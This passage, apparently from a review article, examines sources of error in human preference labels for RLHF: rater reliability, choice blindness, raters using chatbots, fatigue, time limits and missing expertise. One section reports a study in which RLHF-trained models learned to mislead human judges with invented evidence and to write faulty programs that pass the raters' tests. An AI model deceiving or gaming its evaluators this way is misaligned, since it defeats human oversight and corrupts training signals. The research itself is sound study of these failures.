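A rater with a β of 1 behaves as the ordinary model predicts, one with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a β of −1 tends to choose the worse answer. If A's score is one point higher than B's, these three raters choose A with probabilities of 0.73, 0.5 and 0.27. The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and the reliabilities until both stop changing, and it requires no reference labels. Shejole and colleagues report that it works well when many raters click at random. It should also give a low weight to a rater who always clicks on the left, if placement is random.

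The drawback is that the scores come from the same raters whose reliability is in question. If a dataset contained many pairs like the pasta example, the four raters who believed the claim about salt would determine the scores, and the fifth, who looked it up, would get a negative β. The method also needs several raters to have compared the same answers, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair.

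### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether raters would notice if a website misreported their choices. Fifty people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed each participant one answer on a new page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of these cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer.

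Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval: 86.2–94.2%). This is close to the 87% in the original choice-blindness experiment, where people chose between photographs of faces. The interval is probably a little too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, but all 18 detections came from 11 people. Allowing for this would widen the margin from about four percentage points to five or six.

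Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, and then checked the results manually. Leaving aside the 18 detections, there were three kinds:

- In 42 cases, the participant described the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. One had preferred an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page displayed a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.
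- In 69 cases, the justification fitted the answer the participant had really chosen, which was no longer on the screen.
- In 71 cases, the justification was too vague to match to either answer. "Good response. I like it" is typical.

The website recorded each choice before the swap, so these results don't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object corrupt the training signal as much as those who miss it. But ordinary annotation involves no swap, so the label remains the one the rater clicked.

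The experiment is better evidence about memory, though the 91% figure overstates how often participants forgot. To report a swap, participants had to remember their choice and be willing to tell the researcher that the website was wrong. The 69 justifications that fitted the original choice suggest that participants often did remember it. Together with the 18 detections, they make up 44% of the trials. Some participants may have written from memory without reading the page. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who reported nothing during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also allowed pairs that shared most of their wording, and some of these may have been hard to tell apart.

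Participants in the study who didn't notice that a choice wasn't theirs still gave reasons for it, and these justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. Auditing justifications can expose raters who write nonsense, but a sensible justification doesn't establish that the rater chose the answer for that reason, or chose it at all.

It is less clear whether participants held their preferences weakly. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random clicking. But Wu did not ask them to judge the pairs again, and Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to swap comes from tests on language models, not people. A participant who had barely read the two answers would also have missed the swap, so the experiment can't distinguish weak preferences from inattention.

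### Raters who use language models

Raters can also hand the task to a language model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. According to IBTimes Australia's account of the report, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Internal guidelines barred reviewers from using AI detection software because it was unreliable. Reviewers instead had to judge the overall pattern, including repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work.

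Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Deliberately picking the worst answer does about twice as much damage as choosing at random. If careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and a tenth of raters switch to choosing at random, the share of correct labels falls to 77%. If that tenth instead pick the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%.

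Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that contractors submitted gibberish, false information and text from GPT models to a programme that the data-labelling company Scale AI ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Many were still paid. A Scale AI spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said, in a statement reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), that the company removed spam before anything reached customers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the company's spreadsheets labelled some contractors as "cheating". These accounts show that the problem exists on commercial projects, but they don't give a rate.

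The best recent measurements come from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy. They suspected anyone who admitted using a language model or who copied and pasted text in a telling way, such as pasting into every open-ended question. On the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork platform. The Prolific figure comes from only 50 people, so the true rate there could be about 3% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect a coordinated operation, because 40.8% of those participants had closely related internet addresses.

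In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of language models in them. Because this is a proportion of researchers, it is not an estimate of how many crowdworkers use the models. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, but that estimate is now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the platforms have changed.

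All these rates are for written answers, and the rates for preference annotation may be higher or lower. Clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing one, so raters have less reason to cheat. But reading two long answers is tedious, and a rater can paste them into a chatbot and click on its choice without having to paste anything back.

The usual signs of language model use don't work well. Of the 44 researchers who had seen such signs, 28 mentioned unusually fast work, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of 606.5 seconds, against 372 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that raters who use language models are faster. Xu and Malkin also found that switching between browser tabs was an unreliable sign. In preference annotation, relying on it could even penalize the most careful raters, such as the one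 who had to leave the page to look up the claim about salt.

Preventing AI use may not improve the data. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were poor ones, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy.

Language models can also turn individual errors into a shared bias. If ten careless raters all ask the same chatbot, they will give much the same labels, including the same mistakes. Xu and Malkin found that answers from participants suspected of using language models were more similar in meaning to one another than other participants' answers were. In a preference dataset, this similarity would raise agreement between raters, which a developer might mistake for better quality.

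### How much error does inattention explain?

Ghafouri and colleagues reject the view that raters are inconsistent mostly because they aren't paying attention. If that view is right, clarifying tasks and removing careless raters should eliminate most of the inconsistency.

Some evidence links rater errors to inattention. In the study of gaze direction, people who passed all seven attention checks were right on 99.3% of other items that were equally easy. In Xu and Malkin's study, 90.9% of ordinary participants answered a reading comprehension question correctly, compared with 67.4% of suspected language model users. The chatbots they tested all answered it correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that the suspected users relied on a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which timed people as they ranked and selected words, excluded 22 people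 at the first attention checks and screened the remaining 101 again with known-answer items.

However, these results come from easy items, on which raters rarely make mistakes except through carelessness. Preference annotation includes many hard pairs. Removing careless raters does not address the four sources of trouble that Harvey and colleagues list besides error: ambiguity, impossible items, subjectivity and the raters' identities.

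Ghafouri and colleagues objected that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. They did not report how often this happens, but other studies provide examples. One candidate in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* passed the checks but disagreed with nearly everyone. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* recognized identical texts but also disagreed on ordinary pairs.

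Inconsistency among raters who pass attention checks is weak evidence for a cause other than inattention, because passing a check doesn't prove that a rater was attentive throughout. A rater can skim well enough to tell an essay from a recipe and still miss a false claim in the fourth paragraph. A rater who clicks at random on one pair in five will usually pass a set of four checks, and the resulting inconsistency would then seem to have some deeper cause.

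A rough calculation suggests that inattention can't explain all the disagreement between raters. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If careful raters never disagreed and random clicks caused every mismatch, about a third of the labels would have to be random. That seems too many for contractors who had passed a screening test. Careful raters surely disagree sometimes, so the share of random clicks must be smaller. The calculation doesn't cover raters who skim and then choose the longer or tidier answer, because these shortcuts can raise agreement.

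Screening is therefore worth doing, mainly to remove people who hardly read, but there is little reason to expect it to remove most of the error. It would not remove biases that attentive raters share. For example, the four raters who trusted the claim about salt would easily pass a check in which one response was a cruise booking instead of a science essay.

Developers could measure the benefit of removing inattentive raters, since they already have those raters' labels. They could compare the error rate against reference labels with and without those raters, then repeat the comparison after removing the same number of raters at random. The reference labels should include difficult pairs. Developers shouldn't remove raters for often disagreeing with the others, because removing dissenters raises agreement even when the dissenters are right.

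## Fatigue and time limits

A rater who reads carefully in the morning may be skimming by late afternoon. Another may have to skim all day because the project allows two minutes per pair and the answers take three minutes to read. Their labels can look alike, but a break would help only the tired rater, while the hurried one would benefit from more time per pair.

Very little of the evidence on fatigue and time limits comes from preference annotation, and most is from other labelling work, such as classifying tweets or checking figures in tables.

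### What researchers have measured about fatigue

In their 2023 survey, Kaufmann and colleagues mentioned fatigue and boredom as reasons why a rater's effort varies, but there are few figures for preference labels. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) divided 15 professional raters into three groups of five, each of which compared pairs of answers in a different way. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour among raters who chose the better answer, 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and 0.03 among those who used sliders to record how far they supported and opposed each answer.

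These rates are hard to use because Du doesn't explain what "quality" means. If it runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 per hour would add up to almost half the scale over a six-hour shift, which seems too much for professionals. Each group also had only five people, so one rater who tires quickly could account for much of the difference between the methods.

Better evidence that labels change during a shift comes from image annotation. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from a professional platform on which several workers answered the same multiple-choice questions about images. The logs covered 196,446 tasks from one dataset and 16,000 from another. The paper names fatigue within a shift as one of the main causes of answers that differed from the majority's, along with ambiguous images and differences between workers. The platform assigned tasks to workers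 at random, so there is no obvious reason why tired workers would have received harder images. However, measures of agreement can show only that tired workers differ from the group, not that the whole group gets worse.

Some projects try to prevent fatigue without measuring its effect on the labels. Labellers for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 memes, worked in blocks of 45–50 minutes with breaks of 10–15 minutes, and labelled at most 40–50 memes a day. The researchers chose this cap because the labellers said that beyond it their attention faded and they struggled with fine distinctions, especially about sarcasm and offensiveness. They worked six or seven hours a day, so they had roughly seven to ten minutes per meme, including breaks. The labellers' reports are a reasonable guide to when people feel tired, but errors may begin earlier or later.

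*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to each person's mood and fatigue. The study tests this on simulated workers whose fatigue rises after a set number of labels, so its results can't be used to estimate how soon real raters tire.

Fatigue may be less of a problem for crowdworkers than for contractors on full shifts. For studies that run over several occasions, crowdworkers surveyed for *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) preferred sessions averaging under an hour on Prolific and about two hours on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Toloka, a similar platform. But a crowdworker who spends 40 minutes on a developer's pairs may have spent the previous five hours on other people's tasks, and the developer would not know.

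Results on how preference labels vary with the time of day are even harder to find, partly because the necessary records are missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that available datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually omit breaks, workload and time on task. Without this information, researchers can't tell whether a rater who labeled at 11 p.m. had just started work or was in their ninth hour.

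### Falling agreement on Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent record of labels changing over a project. Three undergraduates labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively. After a training round of 65 tweets, they worked separately through seven batches of 500, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The software recorded the time of every label.

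Agreement between students, measured with a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. If the calculation counts all five labels, these values mean that two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Agreement over the whole project was 0.76, which meets a common threshold for "excellent", so the overall figure alone would not have shown the decline.

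Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the three students had begun to label without much thought. Runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third.

Longer runs could have other causes. About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If a careful rater used the labels in these proportions on tweets in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets long. If the proportions were 10%, 30% and 60%, it would be about 1.85. The runs could have lengthened because two students came to favour one label, or because the later batches contained more tweets of one kind. A better test would be to shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. Anyone could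 do this with the timestamps the researchers have released.

Speed did not explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. By the time agreement dropped in the fifth batch, the students were no longer getting faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about. Tweet length made little difference either, with agreement at 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest.

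The strongest predictor of agreement was the delay between the first and last student to label a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 with a delay of more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that small teams label each batch within a fixed window, and expect much higher agreement on the same tweets under a better schedule.

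A delay can't change a label by itself, though, because a student who labels a tweet on Tuesday isn't affected by whether someone else will label it on Friday. Something else must have changed as the average delay grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. By then the students had labelled thousands of tweets and may have been tired of the task. They also had more coursework. The fifth batch coincided with deadlines and tests at the end of a university quarter, and the seventh with preparations for the end of the semester. They may also have drifted apart over those weeks in what they counted as negative. The data can't separate these causes, because they come from only three students on one schedule.

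Agreement may also have been artificially high at the start. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but the three students labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other hundreds of times, so they must have been working at the same time and may have been in the same room. If they discussed the difficult tweets, the early figure of 0.98 would partly reflect their conversations, and the later 0.65 would be closer to how often they agreed independently. There is no direct evidence that they did, but without reference labels, the study can't rule out that the later labels were as accurate as the early ones.

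The kinds of disagreement might have helped to distinguish tiredness from drift. Tired students who click carelessly should confuse all the labels more often, while students who have come to draw one boundary differently should disagree mainly about that boundary. The students confused negative with neutral 1,448 times and positive with neutral 420 times. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe both patterns in the later batches. They report that confusion between negative and neutral increased while confusion involving the two rarest labels stayed negligible, but they also attribute the decline to more confusion across all pairs of labels.

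### Does taking longer improve accuracy?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared labels with a reference, which the Setswana study could not do. The researchers prepared ten greenhouse gas figures, put errors in some of them, and asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check all ten. They presented the figures as ones an AI had extracted from company reports. Experts had already established the right answers.

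The crowdworkers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules of the task, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. Workers can compare two numbers at a glance, but they need some understanding of what the table reports to apply a rule. Accuracy was only 21% on a table where the AI's figure was right but workers had to know about two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity to recognize this. More time would probably not have helped much there, because the workers lacked that knowledge.

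Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between workers' accuracy and their time on the task (below 0.04). But when they divided workers into four groups by time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the version of the task, the slower groups were more accurate. These groups missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more figures that were correct. A few extreme times might explain the discrepancy. A worker who leaves the page open over lunch can distort a correlation, but in a comparison of four groups counts the same as anyone else in the slowest group. The adjusted result doesn't establish that taking longer improved accuracy, because conscientious people may both work slowly and make fewer mistakes.

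This finding is compatible with the Setswana study, which found no link between speed and agreement. People who take longer are often more careful and so tend to be more accurate, but items that take longer are often harder and so tend to produce more errors. Beck and colleagues also saw a hint of this pattern across items. Leaving aside two unusually difficult tables, workers were slightly less accurate on the tables that took them longer. The two tendencies may have cancelled out when Abdulmumin and colleagues compared times across tweets.

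The tasks also differ in how much there is to check. Nine seconds is enough to read a short tweet, and nine more might not settle whether it is ironic, but those extra seconds might be enough to find the right row in a table. Preference annotation includes both kinds of item. A rater may need only seconds to choose between two greetings, but several minutes to check whether salt brings boiling water back to 100 °C. An auditor who flags every label below a single time threshold will therefore flag many sound labels on easy pairs and miss hurried ones on hard pairs.

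Beck and colleagues' study provides little evidence about fatigue, and they acknowledge that the task may have been too short to reveal it. Workers spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but they could have sped up through practice as easily as through waning effort. The same three tables always came first, so the difference may also be because those tables took longer to read.

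### Judging under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an often-discussed study of judgement under time pressure, tested whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after RLHF. Its results are now historical, because it used small models that later ones have long surpassed. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers to questions about long passages. Another ten people, all students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, judged programs and could run their own tests on them. Each rater judged whether a single output was correct, rather than choosing between two.

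The question raters had three minutes per item, and the program raters had ten. For the questions, the researchers trained the model in two ways, with different sources for the reward. The raters' error rates rose in every case:

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Time limit | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar answers and arguments | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
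| Questions | General preferences from Chatbot Arena | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each program | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

No two groups did the same task under different time limits, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time. The limit alone can't explain why errors increased after training, because it was the same before and after. Raters also didn't make less effort after training, since the question raters used their full three minutes in both conditions and the program raters' average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of 600.

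The time limit may still have made the raters easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take a typical reader about 15 minutes. In three minutes, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage. For the rest, raters had to search for key words or trust the model's argument, which sometimes included invented evidence. The people who had supplied the correct answers had no time limit.

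Time pressure alone would not explain the results after RLHF. Raters who ran out of time and guessed would approve about half of the wrong answers. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41% before training to 65% after it for one model, and from 47% to 70% for the other. The models' arguments must have steered raters towards the wrong answers.

The program raters also checked programs in a way that could miss errors. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate this habit, and the trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' tests. These programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely on testing even more. The raters may not have had time to write better tests in ten minutes, or they may have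 thought the simple ones were enough.

Giving more time to the people who provide training labels would not necessarily have prevented the problem. The reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit produced the larger increase on the questions, nearly 16 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. This doesn't suggest that unhurried labels are worse, because the two reward models also learned from different material.

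Wen and colleagues worried that much public preference data comes from people who spend less time than their own raters did, perhaps a minute. Du's raters took an average of 45 seconds to choose between two answers. That is long enough to read about 180 words, so they must have skimmed unless the answers were very short.

These figures measure how long people took, not how long their contracts allowed. To judge a commercial dataset, an auditor needs the time limit in minutes, the penalty for exceeding it, and the date of any change. In Bianet's account, the contractor's client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns. The dates matter because raters label under different conditions before and after such a cut, even if the instructions stay the same.

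### Why hurried or tired raters may make the same mistakes

With a limit of one minute per pair, the rater who looked up the claim about salt would probably not have had time to do so, and might well have chosen the longer answer, as the other four did. Because a time limit applies to every rater, it can prevent all of them from making the same check and leave them with the same misleading impression.

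Fatigue is more likely to produce individual errors if raters tire at different times and on different pairs. But if the software shows all raters the pairs in the same order, they will all be tired when they reach the last ones. A deadline or a long compulsory shift can have the same effect. Even then, raters will share a bias only if they fall back on the same shortcut rather than clicking at random.

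Extra work can bias labels in one direction. Beck and colleagues randomly required some workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The workers with the extra typing rejected fewer figures and accepted more incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The effect was small, but everyone who used that version of the screen was exposed to it. A preference project could create a similar bias by asking for a written reason only when a rater calls an answer "much better", which would give raters, especially tired ones, a reason to choose "slightly better" instead.

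Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the increase in errors was too widespread to have come from a few gullible raters. Error rates rose for 71% of the question raters with one trained model and 76% with the other, and for nine of the ten program raters.

### The rater-state hypothesis

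Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions can change what raters prefer, and that raters who work under the same conditions may change in the same way. They focus mainly on distress rather than ordinary tiredness. A rater who has spent weeks reading prompts about abuse or self-harm might start to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and at length over answers that soon turn to practical advice. Colleagues who have read similar material might develop the same preference.

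The proposal adds the rater's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The formula now gives each answer a separate score for each rater state, such as distress or tiredness, instead of a single true score. If tiredness only stops raters from telling the answers apart, they will choose at random, which shrinks the majority for the better answer. If it makes them prefer the worse answer, enough tired raters could reverse the majority.

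Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that psychological strain from labelling work could affect preference labels. They plan an audit but have no data of their own. The evidence that labelling work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They suggest that strain could affect preference labels because the same workers may move between safety labelling and preference annotation, or because the preference prompts may themselves be distressing. They acknowledge that public sources don't establish how far the two workforces overlap, or whether strain has changed any preference labels.

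Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, only one of which concerns raters directly. They predict that a rater's preference for unconditionally comforting answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires data that only developers and their vendors hold. The other four predictions concern trained models. For example, a model affected by rater state should be especially comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness, and no different from usual on neutral ones. This pattern would be weak evidence about raters, because a developer might have designed the model that way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list this as an alternative explanation, along with the effects of system prompts and later training.

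Their proposed pilot study would not test the hypothesis either, as they make clear. It would only check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, using answers to 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model. An AI model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons for Tulu 3's preference training, so human fatigue or distress could have reached those labels only indirectly.

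The part of the plan on preference data is more useful to an auditor. If raters' states affect their labels, the labels should drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, even when the auditor controls for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If the drift disappears with these controls, the hypothesis loses support. An auditor can test for ordinary fatigue in the same way.

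### What to record and vary

To detect fatigue, an auditor has to know how far into the working day a rater submitted each label. The developer should record a code for each rater, when each pair appeared, when the rater submitted a label, and any breaks. The vendor may be able to add the hours the rater had already worked on other projects that day. For time limits, the developer should also record the limit, whether the time ran out, and the length of the prompt and answers. It should date any changes to the instructions, since they can shift labels for reasons unrelated to fatigue or haste.

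Session records are much easier to interpret if each rater sees the pairs in a different random order, because otherwise the last pairs may be harder than the first. The developer can also place pairs with reference labels both early and late in the session. The auditor should compare each rater's late labels with the same rater's early ones, because the raters who tire most easily may leave early, making the late labels look better overall than if everyone had stayed.

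If accuracy falls during a session and recovers after a break, that would suggest fatigue. A slow decline over several weeks is more ambiguous, as the Setswana study illustrates. To separate the effect of tiredness from that of the delay between two raters' labels, the developer could randomly assign pairs to be labelled by both raters on the same day or a week apart, with half of each group labelled at the start of a shift and half at the end. If delay reduces agreement, agreement should be lower for pairs labelled a week apart even when both raters are fresh, whereas an effect of tiredness should appear at the end of the shift even when both label on the same day.

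To test a time limit, the developer can randomly allow two minutes for some pairs and ten for others. Raters should earn the same hourly rate under both limits, because a difference in pay could also affect accuracy. The test needs pairs that take time to check, since extra time is unlikely to help raters compare two greetings. If the longer limit improves accuracy even on the first pairs of the day, two minutes is too short. If it helps only late in a session, two minutes is enough until raters get tired.

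The auditor needs about 1,100 labels under each condition, all on pairs with reference labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 300 per condition. Both numbers should be higher if a few raters supply most of the labels.

The auditor should also look at which wrong answers the raters choose. Suppose the correct answer is the shorter one in half of the pairs. If half of the mistakes favour the longer answer under the ten-minute limit, but three-quarters do under the two-minute limit, the shorter limit would be adding mistakes that favour longer answers. The auditor should then check whether those mistakes come from most of the raters or only a few.

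## Missing domain expertise

Some mistakes take years of training to recognize, and extra time does little to expose them. Time helps more with simple facts, such as that a spoonful of salt hardly changes the boiling point of water, which most careful raters could find out if they had ten minutes instead of two. To catch the mistakes that require training, some developers hire subject experts as raters. Experts cost more, and the evidence that their labels are better is weaker than one might expect.

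### What raters judge when they can't check the content

Suppose a user asks, "My father has pancreatic cancer and keeps losing weight. What should he eat?" Answer A says in three sentences that he needs calories, shouldn't cut out fat, and should ask his doctors about enzyme capsules to help him digest it. Answer B recommends a low-fat diet. It has a heading for each meal, a shopping list and a menu for the week. Its stated reason is that the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so low-fat meals let it rest.

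The advice in B is dangerous. InsideHook's *Google’s AI Dispenses Inaccurate Medical Information*, citing a *Guardian* investigation, reports that Google's AI told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what experts recommend. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK warned that patients who followed this advice might get too few calories to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

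A rater without medical training can't see the error but still has reasons to prefer B. It covers more ground, is better organized, and includes an explanation whose first half is true. Low-fat food also sounds healthy. A rater could weigh all this carefully, choose B, and pass every attention check on the project. Looking the matter up might not help, because a search could turn up low-fat diets for pancreatitis, a different illness of the same organ, and seem to confirm B. A dietitian who treats cancer patients would spot the error at once.

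Judging an answer by its appearance can work, because people who know a subject often explain it more clearly, and in many pairs the more thorough answer is also the more accurate one. It fails when the answer that looks better is less accurate, which can happen because a language model can write a tidy menu for the wrong diet as easily as for the right one.

### Contractors told to rate outside their field

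Some raters have been instructed to judge answers outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a December 2024 change to the instructions for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background skipping a question about cardiology. The new instructions told contractors not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the prompt to someone better.

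Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, so the reports don't establish that a reward model was trained on these ratings. The instruction is sensible if the project records accuracy separately and lets raters leave it blank. If the project records only an overall preference, the parts a rater understands determine the whole label. On the question about pancreatic cancer, a contractor who followed the instruction would probably choose B. If a dataset includes such notes, an auditor can use them to find the pairs that an expert most needs to check.

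SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that raters told the *Guardian* they had to assess answers on medical matters they weren't qualified to address. These individual accounts don't show how often this happens.

Hiring people with degrees doesn't by itself ensure that raters know the subjects they rate. GlobalLogic, the outsourcing firm that employed the Gemini contractors, also had "super raters", who usually held master's or doctoral degrees. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that they earned $20 or more an hour, while generalists started at $16 for the same kind of work. One of the first 25 super raters had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. That experience may have made him good at grading explanations, but it wouldn't have helped him check answers about cardiology.

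### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, so the two groups can be compared directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the experts have graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares the two groups' labels.

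The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so about half the dataset has no obvious expert label. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

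MultiPref has no reference labels, so these figures can't show which group was right. The experts may have caught errors that the other raters missed, or they may just have had different tastes, and having a graduate degree doesn't make a person's tastes correct.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from expertise, because two pairs of raters from the same group would sometimes conflict too. Suppose that every rater, expert or crowdworker, has a two-thirds chance of choosing the better answer, a one-sixth chance of choosing the worse one and a one-sixth chance of calling a tie. Any two raters will agree half of the time (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36), as MultiPref's experts did. Two such pairs will both be unanimous on 25% of items, close to the 27.6% that Jha found. On those items, the pairs will give different labels 20% of the time and choose opposite winners 10% of the time. These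 numbers are close to Jha's, even though all the raters in the example are equally expert.

The example probably exaggerates the role of chance. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and the easy ones, on which nearly everyone agrees, will be overrepresented among unanimous pairs. But Jha doesn't report a comparison between raters from the same group, and without one we can't treat the 9.2% figure as the effect of expertise. One simple test is to calculate how often one expert agrees with one crowdworker. If the groups differ systematically, this rate should be lower than the average of the rates at which two experts agree and two crowdworkers agree.

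Jha's second dataset is another reason for caution. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group was made up of ordinary crowdworkers, but they disagreed about as much as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref did.

The size of the effect also depends on how one counts pairs on which a group was split. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs tend to be easier. But when Jha included all 10,461 pairs and counted each split as a tie, only 2.5% had opposite winners. Both percentages describe roughly the same 265 pairs, on which both experts chose one answer and both crowdworkers chose the other. Other ways of resolving splits gave figures of up to 29.8%, mostly because they assigned a winner where a group had disagreed.

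Expert and crowdworker labels seem to show a small but real difference between the groups. Switching from expert to crowdworker labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would typically produce changes of a point or less. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but Jha warns against taking reassurance from this, because two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that shifts of the same size would have an 86% chance of displacing at least one model in a ranking of ten.

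Jha also had three open-weight language models judge a sample of the pairs. On pairs where a model kept its choice after Jha swapped the order of the answers, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On all pairs in the sample, the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three were compatible with zero. Jha suggests that the models may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences in training, but had no way to test this. Another possibility is that the crowdworkers' labels are easier to predict, for example because they follow visible features more closely. In either case, a developer shouldn't take an LLM judge's agreement with crowdworkers as evidence that the crowdworkers were right.

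### Tasks on which expertise made little difference

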